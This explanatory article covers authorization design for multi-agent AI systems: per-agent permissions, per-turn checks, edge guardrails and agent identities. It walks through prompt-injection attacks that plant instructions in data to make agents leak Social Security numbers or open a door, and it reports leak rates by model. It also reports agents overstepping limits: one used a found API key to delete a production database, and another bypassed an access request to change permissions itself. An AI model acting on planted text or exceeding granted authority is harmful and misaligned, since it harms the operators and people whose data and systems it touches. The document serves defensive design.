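# Permissions, checks and audit records for each agent and turn in multi-agent AI systems

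## How a multi-agent system keeps state and takes actions

In a multi-agent AI system, several AI agents divide a task among themselves and pass messages to one another. An agent is a language model with instructions, tools and memory that chooses its own next action. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists operating-system automation, software development and scientific discovery as fields that use such systems. *Handoffs*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, describes a customer-support application with separate agents for bookings, refunds and common questions.

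Agents of this kind can pay out money, change records and send mail, so operators need to limit what they can do. Many operators use software to screen only the customer's messages and the system's replies, leaving the steps in between unchecked. The alternative is to give each agent its own narrow permissions, check each action against the current state of the conversation, and record each turn in a log the agent cannot alter. How much this adds depends on what the system does between receiving the customer's message and replying.

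### From text to action

A language model by itself produces only text. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes how software around the model turns some of that text into actions. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema (a formal specification of the tool's arguments and their types). The model may respond with a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text containing a tool's name and values for its arguments. The application runs the matching code and sends the result back along with the whole exchange so far. The model then either answers in words or makes another call.

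Ordinary code carries out every action that has an effect. In one of OpenAI's samples, the program compares the function name the model requested with the functions it has. For `send_email`, it passes the recipient and body from the model's arguments to a function that sends the mail. It raises an error if the name is unknown. A refund works the same way. The model writes something like `pay_refund(order=4417, amount=40)`, and a function reads the two values, contacts the payment company with the shop's credentials, and adds a row to the shop's database. Until that function starts, no money has moved and the software can still refuse the refund at any of several points, some better than others.

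OpenAI also offers a strict mode, which makes calls conform to the schema. Strict mode doesn't check whether a call is authorized, and a refund on a stranger's order fits the same schema as a refund on the customer's own. In the same guide, OpenAI advises developers to leave out any argument the application already knows. OpenAI presents this as a way to reduce the model's work, but it does more for security than strict mode does. For example, if the customer has picked an order from a menu, the guide recommends a `submit_refund` tool with no parameters. Code supplies the order number, so the model cannot name the wrong order.

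A tool call is a request by an agent that makes software outside the model read, write, send or run something. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, include low-risk reads as well as high-consequence writes, because both raise the question of who authorised them.

### Turns and state

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's work as calling tools in a loop on a person's behalf. For example, if someone asks for a summary of mentions of an event in recent emails, saved to a file, the agent searches the mailbox, retrieves messages and writes to disk. In the loop described in OpenAI's *Running agents*, the software calls the model and inspects the output. If the output contains tool calls, the software executes them and calls the model again. If the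 model has handed the work to another agent, the software switches to that agent and continues. The loop stops when the model gives an answer that requests no further tool.

A turn begins when an agent receives a message from a user or another agent, ends when that agent replies, and includes the tool calls in between. OpenAI uses the word more broadly to mean one whole run of the loop, which may involve several agents. The smaller unit suits permissions better because each turn then has exactly one agent whose authority needs checking.

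The model retains nothing of the conversation between calls, so something else has to store it and supply it again. OpenAI lists four ways to do this: the application keeps the full history itself, a session keeps it in storage that the developer controls, OpenAI's servers keep it under a conversation ID, or each request points back to the previous response. State is everything that carries over between turns: the conversation, stored memory, approvals given and changes made in outside systems.

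Ji and colleagues put the moving parts into a formal model. An agent *a* is a function that takes its context *c_a* and a set *E_a* of incoming events (a user's query, a tool's result, a retrieved document) and returns a set of actions *T_a* and a reply *r_a*:

(*T_a*, *r_a*) = agent_a(*c_a*, *E_a*)

An action is either a tool call, written (*a*, *t*, args), or a message to another agent, written (*a₁*, *a₂*, msg). After each step the system adds the agent's actions and reply to its context,

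*c_a*′ = *c_a* ∪ *T_a* ∪ {*r_a*},

and the round ends once no agent generates a new action. The state of the whole system is the triple *S* = (*C*, *T*, *R*): all the agents' contexts, the actions they have just generated, and their replies. So whatever an agent wrote at one step, sensible or not, is part of its input at the next. The triple leaves out the contents of databases, which is a reasonable economy for studying how bad instructions spread. A shop that wants to know whether it has already refunded an order has to look in its ledger, though, which is why the wider definition of state includes outside systems.

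### The refund desk

A hypothetical online shop has a refund desk made up of four agents. A front agent talks to customers, a records agent reads orders, a refunds agent issues refunds, and a mail agent writes to customers. The desk handles 10,000 conversations a day, each with 6 turns across all agents and 2 tool calls per turn. That makes 60,000 turns and 120,000 tool calls a day, or an average of about 83 calls a minute.

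The front agent relies on delegation, in which one agent passes a task, with some authority, to another. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes two forms. In a handoff, a specialist takes over the conversation. With agents as tools, a manager calls the specialist, gets a result and remains responsible for the reply. Docker's *Handoff Tool* makes the same distinction for another vendor's software. The refund desk uses agents as tools, with the front agent as manager. In both forms, the model delegates by making a tool call (OpenAI's example is `transfer_to_refund_agent`), so delegations count towards the 120,000 tool calls.

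OpenAI advises developers to start with one agent and add specialists only for a material gain, since every split adds more prompts and more points that need approval. It counts isolation as one such gain, and the system here is split for that reason, because three of its four agents don't need the ability to make payments.

One ordinary refund goes as follows. A customer has logged in and writes that the $40 kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked.

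| Turn | Agent and incoming message | Tool calls | State it reads | State it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Front agent, from the customer: the kettle is cracked | `find_customer`, `ask_records` | Login session, customer account | The order's details and an offer of $40, in the conversation |
| 2 | Records agent, from the front agent: look up order 4417 | `read_order`, `read_delivery` | Order database, courier's record | Price and delivery date, in its reply |
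| 3 | Front agent, from the customer: yes, refund it | `ask_refunds`, `ask_mail` | The conversation, with the offer | The customer's consent, the refund reference |
| 4 | Refunds agent, from the front agent: pay $40 on order 4417 | `read_payments`, `pay_refund` | Payment ledger | A $40 refund in the ledger |
| 5 | Mail agent, from the front agent: confirm the refund | `read_contact`, `send_email` | Customer's address, refund reference | An email in the customer's inbox |
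| 6 | Front agent, from the customer: when will the money arrive? | `search_help`, `close_case` | The conversation, a help page | A closed case |

Turn 2 happens inside turn 1, and turns 4 and 5 happen inside turn 3, because the front agent waits for its specialists before it replies. OpenAI counts runs, so it would call this three turns. Of the twelve tool calls, six only read and three delegate. The other three, `pay_refund`, `send_email` and `close_case`, make changes that last after the conversation ends, and sending the email is irreversible.

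The weak point is between turns 3 and 4. The customer's consent is in the front agent's conversation, and the refunds agent receives only a message from the front agent asking it to pay. Unless some other software looks up what the customer wrote, the refunds agent has to rely on that message as evidence that the customer agreed.

### Where a control can act

An edge guardrail checks only what enters the system from the user or leaves it for the user. At the refund desk, it checks the customer's three messages and the front agent's three replies, but none of the twelve tool calls. The labels in developers' tools can be misleading. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes "agent-level" guardrails, which a developer attaches to a particular agent. However, the input kind runs only for the first agent in the chain and the output kind only for the agent that produces the final answer,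 so in a chain of several agents they act at the edge.

A per-agent control sets a fixed limit on what one agent may do, regardless of the conversation. For example, only the refunds agent may call `pay_refund`, and the records agent may read orders but not change them. The software can apply these rules by checking only which agent is calling which tool.

A per-turn control also depends on the state at that moment. In turn 4, the software would let `pay_refund` run only if order 4417 belongs to the logged-in customer, the customer agreed in turn 3, the amount is no more than the price, and the ledger holds no earlier refund for the order. If the refunds agent mistakenly makes the same call twice, the per-agent rule allows both calls because the agent and tool are the same, but the per-turn rule stops the second because the first changed the ledger. The surrounding software also writes an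 audit record of what the agent read, whether the rule allowed the call, and what happened in that turn. Similarly, OpenAI advises developers of manager-style systems who need a check around every tool call to put it next to the tool that creates the side effect.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads, which the agent then obeys as an instruction. Ji and colleagues built an example in which a smart-home agent reads out messages left by guests and can also open the front door, which guests are not allowed to do. The researchers combined the owner's harmless request to hear the messages with an attacker's instruction to open the door. They tested this attack on SecAlign, which trains models to resist such instructions, and found that the attack remained highly feasible.

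Training has trouble here because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made this argument in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. It describes current defences as attempts to overlay the concepts of instructions and reading material on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's view that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be totally mitigated.

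A confused deputy is a trusted component tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from Hardy (1988). *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler (a program that translates other programs) had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was also in that directory. Users could tell the compiler where to put debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and Tymshare lost the billing data.

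Hardy says the problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had no way to state which one it was using for each file. He adds that the code for debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when somebody later gave the compiler the licence. An agent's instructions can become wrong in the same way when a developer adds a tool, even if nobody has changed the instructions.

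At the refund desk, the refunds agent is the obvious candidate for a confused deputy. A customer persuades the front agent to request a refund on a stranger's order, to a new card, and the refunds agent pays because it has authority to pay. Ji and colleagues classify attacks through messages between agents as confused-deputy attacks and list them separately from prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues treat injection itself as a variant of the confused deputy, in which an agent uses the user's authority to follow text from an untrusted source, and the NCSC takes a similar view. The broader reading is more useful for designing controls. Software that checks a payment against the customer's authority only has to establish that the customer has no claim to the order, and does not have to recognise the planted text. The check would not stop planted text that gets the desk to refund the customer's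 own undamaged kettle, because that refund is within the customer's authority.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

The principles behind these controls predate AI agents by half a century. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), written for shared mainframes, defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, "thus the unit of accountability". In one of its examples, an airline's human reservation agent may make and cancel bookings, while a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for the flights in his charge. The airline withholds the list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management.

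The rule there is least privilege. As defined in the paper's first section, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, it means that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also makes misuse easier to investigate, because only a few programs could have misused the privilege. If an unexplained refund turns up and only one agent can pay refunds, investigators can start with that agent's turns.

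Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should distrust reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. An application would be reusing an earlier result if it established in turn 1 that order 4417 qualified for a refund and relied on that answer in turn 4. At the refund desk, the rule means 120,000 checks a day, so a check that wrongly refused one call in a thousand would block about 120 legitimate calls daily.

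A companion principle, fail-safe defaults, is to deny access unless a rule explicitly permits it. This makes mistakes in the rules easier to notice, because someone blocked by a missing permission will complain, whereas an action allowed by a missing prohibition may go unnoticed.

Agents make both main principles harder to apply. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action outside the minimal set that the user's request requires, and acknowledge that this set is often unknown in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the agent's changing task. A phone app's developer can list its permissions once because the app does a fixed job, but an agent's job is whatever the user has just typed. Complete mediation also requires checking actions at a level where rules are meaningful. Some agents operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule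 about refunds cannot apply to a click at a given spot on the screen. One system the paper discusses, ceLLMate, therefore applies its rules to the messages the browser sends to the website. The refund desk is an easier case because its developers gave it a tool called `pay_refund`, which a rule can refer to by name.

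## What guardrails at the edge catch and miss

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a code library for building systems of one or more agents, has three kinds of guardrail. An input guardrail checks the user's message, an output guardrail checks the final answer, and a tool guardrail checks a tool's arguments before it runs and its result afterwards. In a chain of agents, the first two run only at the start and end, so any checks in between depend on tool guardrails, which run only on the tools a developer has attached them to.

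Some parts of a system cannot have tool guardrails. The SDK applies these guardrails to function tools, whose code the developer supplies. OpenAI's *ガードレール*, the Japanese edition of the SDK's guide, explains that they don't apply to handoffs. The model requests a handoff like any other tool, but the SDK executes it by a separate route. An agent used as a tool has no setting for a tool guardrail either. Hosted tools are also excluded, and the Python edition, *Guardrails*, lists web search, file search and the code interpreter among them. Arcjet, which sells its own checks for the SDK, reviewed OpenAI's documentation on 25 September 2026 and found handoffs and hosted tools still excluded. By then developers could attach tool guardrails to tools from a local MCP server, a program that offers tools to models through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol.

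### The refund desk with guardrails at the edge

Suppose the refund desk's only guardrails are an input guardrail and an output guardrail on the front agent. In the conversation about the cracked kettle, the guardrails check the customer's three messages and the three replies, but none of the twelve tool calls or their twelve results. That leaves 24 of the conversation's 30 pieces of text unchecked, or 240,000 a day across 10,000 such conversations.

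| Event | Do the front agent's guardrails check it? | Could a tool guardrail check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer writes (three times) | Yes | No |
| The front agent replies (three times) | Yes | No |
| The agents call the shop's own tools, such as `read_delivery` and `pay_refund` (nine times) | No | Yes |
| The front agent calls a specialist, such as `ask_refunds` (three times) | No | Not directly |

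The developers can manage the gap in the last row by putting a guardrail on `pay_refund` itself. That guardrail receives only an order number and an amount, so it needs extra code to look up the customer's consent.

An input guardrail can also trigger too late. By default, the SDK starts it with the agent to save time. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the JavaScript edition of the guide, warns that the agent may already have run tools when the guardrail triggers. If the customer's second message contains something the guardrail should block, the refunds agent may have paid before the check finishes. Setting `runInParallel` to false makes the agent wait for the check, but slows the reply.

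A guardrail can also break, especially when it works by calling a second model. OpenAI publishes a separate library of ready-made checks, also called Guardrails. According to its *Quickstart* guide, if a check cannot run, for instance because someone has misspelt a model's name in the settings, the library by default reports that the check found nothing wrong, and the system carries on. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe", which is nearly the opposite of what Saltzer and Schroeder meant by fail-safe defaults, where access is refused unless there is permission for it. A stricter setting raises an error when a check cannot run.

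Arcjet concludes that how an Agents SDK guardrail behaves in an outage depends on how the developer coded it. Arcjet's own screen for incoming text lets requests through when it cannot run, while its tool checks refuse them. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends blocking an action if its review times out. Blocking by default also suits `pay_refund`, since a delayed refund is easier to fix than a wrong one.

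### Instructions that arrive in a tool result

Even a working edge guardrail receives only the text at the edge, and an attacker can plant instructions elsewhere. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a small office system. A manager agent, called an orchestrator, splits requests into subtasks for a database agent and a notification agent that sends email. The employee database has a public table and a private one containing Social Security numbers. The database agent can read the private table only while serving a user authorized to see it, so an outsider cannot get the numbers by asking for them, however persuasive the request.

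The attacker therefore plants an instruction in a text field of the public table. Later, someone with access to the private data asks an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague works in. The database agent reads the planted text along with the answer and fetches the numbers. It then gets the orchestrator to have the notification agent email them to the attacker. An input guardrail would check only the harmless question about a colleague. The email goes out through a tool, so an output guardrail would not check it.

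Naik and colleagues wrote ten attack texts, each in two versions, one with the names of the database's tables and one without. They ran every version ten times with each combination of five ordinary questions and three database sizes, for a total of 3,000 runs per model (10 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 10). A run counted as a successful attack only if the right data arrived at the right address. They divided the number of runs by the number of successes to get the expected number of queries per leak.

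| Model | Queries per leak, attacker knows the table names | Queries per leak, attacker doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, otherwise no leak | No leak |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leak | No leak |

Hiding the table names gave little protection. Choosing a resistant model helped much more, but the resistance didn't carry over to a slightly different system. In a variant without the notification agent, where the planted text was an instruction to copy the private data into the public table, Claude Sonnet 4 leaked data about once in 78 queries with the smallest database and about once in 450 to 500 with the larger ones. Naik and colleagues hypothesize that the model resisted the original attack because its training against phishing made it more likely to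 reject suspicious email addresses.

They also tested systems that mixed models. With Claude Sonnet 4 as orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini running the agents below it, the attack succeeded once in 6 to 16 queries. The weaker model had paraphrased the planted instruction, so the orchestrator received a request with no obvious sign of an attack. With the two models swapped, four of the six test conditions produced no leak. A strong orchestrator is therefore poor protection if a weaker model reads the outside material.

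Naik and colleagues warn that even a rate of one in 500 could lead to a leak within five days at a company of 100 people. That estimate assumes that everyone makes one query a day, has access to the private table and reads the planted record. At a real company, a leak would probably take longer. But the attacker only has to plant the text once, and GPT-4.1 mini would need fewer than ten such queries to leak data. All five models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about newer models.

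The only defence Naik and colleagues tested was the access control on the private table, so their results don't show how well any particular inner check would have worked. They recommend a monitor before and after every message between agents, as well as checks on data when it enters the database. At the refund desk, the courier's record is the equivalent of the public table. Anyone who can write a delivery note can put text in front of the records agent in turn 2, and the customer's own messages will look normal throughout.

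### Leaks that never reach the reply

Agents can also mishandle private data with no attacker involved. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that confirmed an appointment in a message to the user that leaked nothing, but had sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent that was only supposed to verify something. The paper introduces a benchmark to measure how often this happens.

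The benchmark contains 1,000 scenarios, 250 each from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario has 29 sensitive fields, such as a diagnosis or an account number, and the task needs three of them. Experts in each domain decided which ones. A leak occurs when any other sensitive field appears in a channel where it doesn't belong. The benchmark covers seven channels: the final answer, messages between agents, data sent to tools, data returned by tools, shared memory, logs, and files the agents produce.

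El Yagoubi and colleagues ran each scenario on five models, once with a single agent and once with two, a coordinator and a worker. After excluding failed runs, they checked the final answers, the messages between agents and the shared memory in the remaining 4,979 pairs for leaks. Pattern matching caught verbatim leaks, and a language model judged whether the agents had paraphrased a sensitive fact. Paraphrases accounted for 82% of detections. A human expert reviewed 100 detected leaks and agreed with 94 of them.

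With two agents, the final answer leaked in 27.2% of runs, messages between agents in 68.8% and shared memory in 46.7%. At least one channel leaked in 68.9% of runs. In 2,076 runs (41.7%), internal channels leaked but the final answer did not.

El Yagoubi and colleagues report that an audit of outputs alone misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is a share of all runs, including those where nothing leaked. Among the runs that did leak, an output audit would miss about 60% (41.7 / 68.9). Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least, in 3.3% of final answers and 28.1% of messages between agents, but an output audit would have missed about 88% of its leaking runs, compared with about half for Mistral Large, which leaked in nearly every run. A clean output is therefore weak evidence about what happens inside the system, and in this comparison it was weakest for the model that leaked least.

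The absolute leak rate is less certain than the gap between the channels. In a smaller test without attacks, messages between agents leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs on four popular frameworks. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the higher rate in the main experiment to the attacks in half its scenarios. But their own breakdown shows a rate of 69.3% in the main experiment's scenarios without attacks, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps the choice of scenarios. The breakdown also suggests that most of this leaking would occur without an attacker. Agents tend to pass along everything they know about a task when they delegate it.

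How much harm this does depends on who can read the messages. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish sharing more than a task requires from an actual breach, and most of what they measured is oversharing. If the front agent sends the mail agent a customer's whole account when an address would do, no outsider has learned anything. But the extra copies give an attacker more places to look, and data protection law in some jurisdictions limits internal sharing too. More worryingly, in a test of 100 scenarios per model, agents put sensitive data into calls to external tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios. Data in those calls may leave the organisation even when the answer to the user contains none of it.

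The same researchers compared several defences on scenarios without attacks. PromptGuard and Llama Guard are Meta's models for screening text, and an output sanitiser removes sensitive data from the final answer.

| Defence | Runs with a leak in the final answer | Runs with an internal leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
| Separate roles for agents | 22% | 28% |
| Instruction to protect privacy | 19% | 29% |
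| PromptGuard | 8% | 29% |
| Llama Guard | 6% | 30% |
| Output sanitiser | 1% | 31% |

The sanitiser almost eliminated leaks to the user but had no effect on internal leaks, because it never received the internal messages. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a prototype that applied similar redaction to messages between agents and to writes to memory. In 120 scenarios, it cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%. The share of tasks the system completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed the data it removed. If that loss carried over to the refund desk, about 470 more conversations would fail each day. Completion was much lower under a blanket ban on sharing sensitive data, between 35% and 65% in a separate set of 50 scenarios. Controls on internal messages therefore have to distinguish the fields a task needs from the rest, which takes more work than screening the final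 answer.

This experiment used two agents in a fixed arrangement, which is a small sample of the systems people build, and its models are older than those in the previous experiment. Neither limitation affects the point about where the sanitiser sits, because software that receives only the final answer will miss an internal leak whatever model produced it.

### Harm before the reply, and harm that adds up

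An output guardrail runs only after the front agent has finished, and by then the refunds agent has already paid. If the refund went to the wrong card, the guardrail can't detect this from the reply, which only tells the customer that a refund is on its way. Blocking the reply would leave the customer uninformed and wouldn't recover the money. Arcjet describes developers who add an input guardrail and then wonder why a refund tool still ran. The guardrail screened the text, but no software had decided whether to authorise the call.

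Harm can also come from a series of actions that are each acceptable. Suppose a customer asks for $25 back on the $40 kettle because of a dent, and the next day asks for another $25 because the lid is missing. Each request is polite and for less than the price, but the shop has now refunded $50 on a $40 order. An edge guardrail that checks one message at a time would allow both requests. So would a tool guardrail inside the system, on `pay_refund`, if it only compared each amount with the price. The check has to read the ledger and limit the total refunded.

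Combinations of different actions cause similar problems. In the office system that Naik and colleagues attacked, the database agent had permission to read the private table for a privileged user, and the notification agent had permission to send email. Private data leaked when the system did one after the other. A rule applied to each agent separately would permit both steps, so the software also needs to track that the text of the email came from the private table.

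### The case for checking at the edge

Edge guardrails are still useful, at modest cost. OpenAI recommends them for running a small, fast model before a large one, so that unwanted requests never reach the expensive model. Its example is a customer-support agent that people use for their maths homework. The saving depends on making the agent wait for the check, because by default the large model starts before the check finishes. OpenAI gives no figures for cost, delay or the share of bad requests caught, so operators have to measure these on their own traffic.

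An openly abusive or off-topic message is easiest to stop before the front agent turns it into instructions for three specialists. After that, the software would have to recognise the same request in several paraphrases. Naik and colleagues found that one agent's paraphrase was enough to hide an attack from the next agent.

Edge checks are also easier to manage because they sit in one place. In an example from OpenAI, a private equity firm's assistant routes questions to several specialist agents, and the firm keeps its rules in one central package. Compliance staff can review such a package without reading every agent's code, and developers can add a specialist without writing a new input filter. If twelve tools each have their own check, somebody has to decide on twelve sets of rules and keep them up to date.

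Checking tool calls is not necessarily more expensive to run than checking at the edge, even though the refund desk needs 120,000 tool-call checks a day and only 60,000 edge checks. An edge check on free text often needs a call to a model, whereas a rule on `pay_refund` can be a few lines of ordinary code that compare an order's owner with the logged-in customer. The extra work of the finer controls is mainly in designing and maintaining them.

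The fall from 48% to 1% in El Yagoubi's comparison suggests that the edge is the right place for a final check on data that must not reach the user. Sometimes it is the only place where a check is possible. If the shop used a courier company's own agent to trace lost parcels, it could not see or stop that agent's tool calls or messages. It could only limit what it sent and screen what came back. This would be an edge guardrail from the courier's side, but for the refund desk it would be a check on one step inside the system.

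Suppliers have started to add checks inside the system as well as at its edge. AWS has published a design for its agent kit that puts guardrails at several checkpoints and assumes the agent already has least-privilege access to tools. OpenAI's library of ready-made checks runs its prompt-injection detector before and after each tool call, according to the library's *Quickstart*, and leaves checks for personal data and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) at the edge. This placement matches the two experiments, in which planted instructions arrived through a tool result and a sanitiser worked well on the final answer.

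### When the finer controls are worth having

A system needs checks beyond the edge if harm can happen without passing through the reply, as it can when any agent pays, deletes, publishes or sends something. The risk is greatest when the system also reads text that outsiders can write, because they can then influence the action. The refund desk meets both conditions, so `pay_refund` and `send_email` need their own checks, whatever the front agent's guardrails do. Its help-page search doesn't need one as long as only the shop's staff can edit the pages.

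The choice is less clear for a system that only passes information around. If its agents handle medical or financial records and some agents don't need most of the fields, the results from *AgentLeak* justify limiting what each agent receives. If all the agents work with the same non-sensitive material, redacting their messages would protect very little, and the system would complete fewer tasks.

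A single agent that only reads usually needs only guardrails at the edge, if the user may see everything the agent can read and its tools run inside the operator's own systems. It has no other agent to leak to and cannot change anything, so a mistake can reach the user only in the reply, where an output guardrail can check it. An agent with web search doesn't meet the second condition, because each query sends text to an outside company. A staff assistant whose only tool searches the company handbook meets both conditions. If its developer later adds a tool that files leave requests, that tool needs its own check, because the assistant can then change records before it replies.

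## Giving each agent an identity and limited authority

The shop can restrict refunds to the refunds agent only if the payment system can distinguish that agent from the other three. Before writing such rules, the shop has to decide how each agent will prove its identity and how much authority it will have.

### Listing the agents

An inventory of agents records each agent's owner, purpose, credentials, tools, accessible data and expiry date. Surapani and colleagues propose also recording its model, memory stores and retrieval sources, and whether it may create sub-agents.

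Developers can start from the systems themselves, because people forget what they have connected. They list every credential in use and trace each one to the program that uses it. Then they read each agent's tools out of its code and look up what the credential behind each tool can reach, which is often more than the tool's name suggests. A manager takes ownership of the agent, states its purpose in a sentence and removes any tool that the purpose doesn't require. For the refund desk, the result might look like this, with a named person in place of each job title:

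| | Front agent | Records agent | Refunds agent | Mail agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Customer service manager | Order systems manager | Payments manager | Customer service manager |
| Purpose | Talk to customers and pass work to specialists | Look up orders and deliveries | Pay refunds on customers' orders | Write to customers about their cases |
| Credentials | Own identity, plus the right to request a specialist's token | Own identity, plus a read-only token | Own identity, plus a token for one refund at a time | Own identity, plus a token for one email at a time |
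| Tools | `find_customer`, `ask_records`, `ask_refunds`, `ask_mail`, `search_help`, `close_case` | `read_order`, `read_delivery` | `read_payments`, `pay_refund` | `read_contact`, `send_email` |
| Reachable data | The logged-in customer's account, the conversation, help pages | That customer's orders and courier records | Ledger entries for the order in hand | That customer's address, the refund reference |
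| Expires | 31 March 2027 | 31 March 2027 | 31 December 2026 | 31 March 2027 |

The agent's identity stops working on its expiry date unless the owner renews it. The refunds agent has the earliest date because it handles money. Expiry mainly guards against neglect. Delinea (2026), which sells access-control software, surveyed 1,000 senior finance leaders and found that a sizable share of those using AI had agents that kept running after the person who deployed them left. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), also a vendor survey, found that organisations had paused or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, often without removing the credentials.

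The credentials row should include any credential the agent can find, as well as those the shop gave it. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l'IA l'accès aux données sensibles ?* describes an incident at the company PocketOS in April 2026. A coding agent in a test environment hit a credentials error, found an unrelated API key (a secret string that gives a program access to a service), and used it to delete the production database and its backups in nine seconds. A list of the credentials PocketOS had issued to the agent would have omitted that key.

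The inventory also goes out of date whenever somebody adds a tool. Surapani and colleagues would require new approval when a tool is added or its description changes, because either can expand what an agent can do without any change to its code. They give each identity one of four states: registered, active, suspended or retired. A retired agent stays in the inventory because old audit records still refer to it.

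Unregistered agents don't appear in any inventory. Surapani and colleagues call them shadow agents and warn that heavy approval procedures encourage people to create them. They propose making registration easier than bypassing it, for example by issuing a credential with narrow permissions as soon as a developer fills in the form.

### Shared accounts and borrowed logins

Suppose the developers save time by running all four agents under one service account, `refund-desk`. The account needs every permission that any of the agents needs, so it can read orders, pay refunds and send mail. The payment company receives the same credential whichever agent is calling. The records agent still has no `pay_refund` tool, but nothing else now prevents it from paying refunds. If text in a courier's note gets the agent to reach the payment service by another route, the shared credential will authorize the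 payment. Afterwards, the ledger shows only that `refund-desk` paid, so investigators can't tell from it which of the four agents was responsible.

If the agents run under the login of the supervisor who launched them, they get her permissions too. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* describes such permissions as accumulating over years and unrelated to the agent's task. The log also records all 60,000 turns a day under her name, though she knows nothing about most of them.

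An agent can exceed its authority even when no attacker is involved. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product manager Vivek Vuppala describes testing an assistant meant to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly. Vuppala points out that if the agent uses a shared administrator's account, such a change looks legitimate in the log, which doesn't record who asked for it. In his design, the agent's connection can only check access. A separate service holds the credential for changing it, which the agent never sees.

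The payment system needs to receive both the customer's identity and the agent's with each call. An agent using only the customer's login could not open another customer's order, so it could not serve as a confused deputy against that person. But it also could not pay money out of the shop's account, because customers have no permission to do so, and the log would attribute the agent's mistakes to the customer.

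Many organisations do not give each agent its own identity. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Agents used a shared or generic service account at 43% of organisations, their own identity at 36% and a human user's identity at 31%. The figures overlap because many organisations do more than one of these. Most organisations could not clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's.

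Surapani and colleagues conclude that no single kind of credential is enough for an agent with its own identity. Anyone who holds an API key can use it, so the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a thief. A workload identity, which a cloud platform issues to identify a running program, is short-lived and hard to steal, but doesn't show which customer the program is serving. A login token from OpenID Connect, a standard for signing in, identifies the customer but doesn't authorise an action such as a refund.

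They therefore separate the credential that proves which program is running from the authority to act. The software grants that authority only when the agent proposes a particular action and the action passes a check. The refunds agent would start each day with an identity but no authority to make payments.

### Who passed on authority, and where information came from

Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals in an agent system in five layers: the user, the operator, the lead agent (their "orchestrator"), the sub-agents, and the tool endpoints (the services and databases that carry out the calls). At the refund desk, these are the customer, the shop, the front agent, the three specialists, and systems such as the order database and the payment company's service.

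The agents may do only what both the customer's and the shop's permissions allow. Customers may claim refunds only on their own orders. Suppose the shop lets the desk pay at most $80 without involving staff. The agents may then refund this customer up to $80 on order 4417, but they may not refund $200 on the customer's own order or any amount on a stranger's.

Authority can grow by accident as agents delegate tasks to one another. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The lead agent passes that request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The payment service can identify the caller but can't detect that the request came from an email.

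Surapani and colleagues keep two graphs to catch this. The delegation graph records who passed authority to whom, and the provenance graph records where each piece of information came from. At the refund desk, authority passes from the customer and the shop to the front agent, then to the refunds agent. Information can take a different route, from the courier's record to the records agent, then to the front agent, then to the refunds agent. The records agent has authority to read the courier's record, but the courier has no authority to request a refund.

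The two graphs are easy to confuse because the same message between agents can carry both information and authority. If the front agent treats a request as authorised because it came from the records agent, it has mistaken a source of information for a source of authority. Before allowing `pay_refund`, the software has to establish that the delegation covers the payment and that the text that prompted it came from someone entitled to ask. A token can show what the delegation covers, but establishing where the text came from depends on provenance labels, which belong with the checks on messages between agents.

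### Delegation that only narrows

At 14:00 the customer agrees to the refund. The shop's authorization server, the software that issues its tokens, gives the front agent authority to refund order 4417 once, within ten minutes, for at most $80. The front agent cannot pay refunds itself, so it asks the server to issue a token to the refunds agent. The server should issue it only if the new grant is no broader than the front agent's in any respect.

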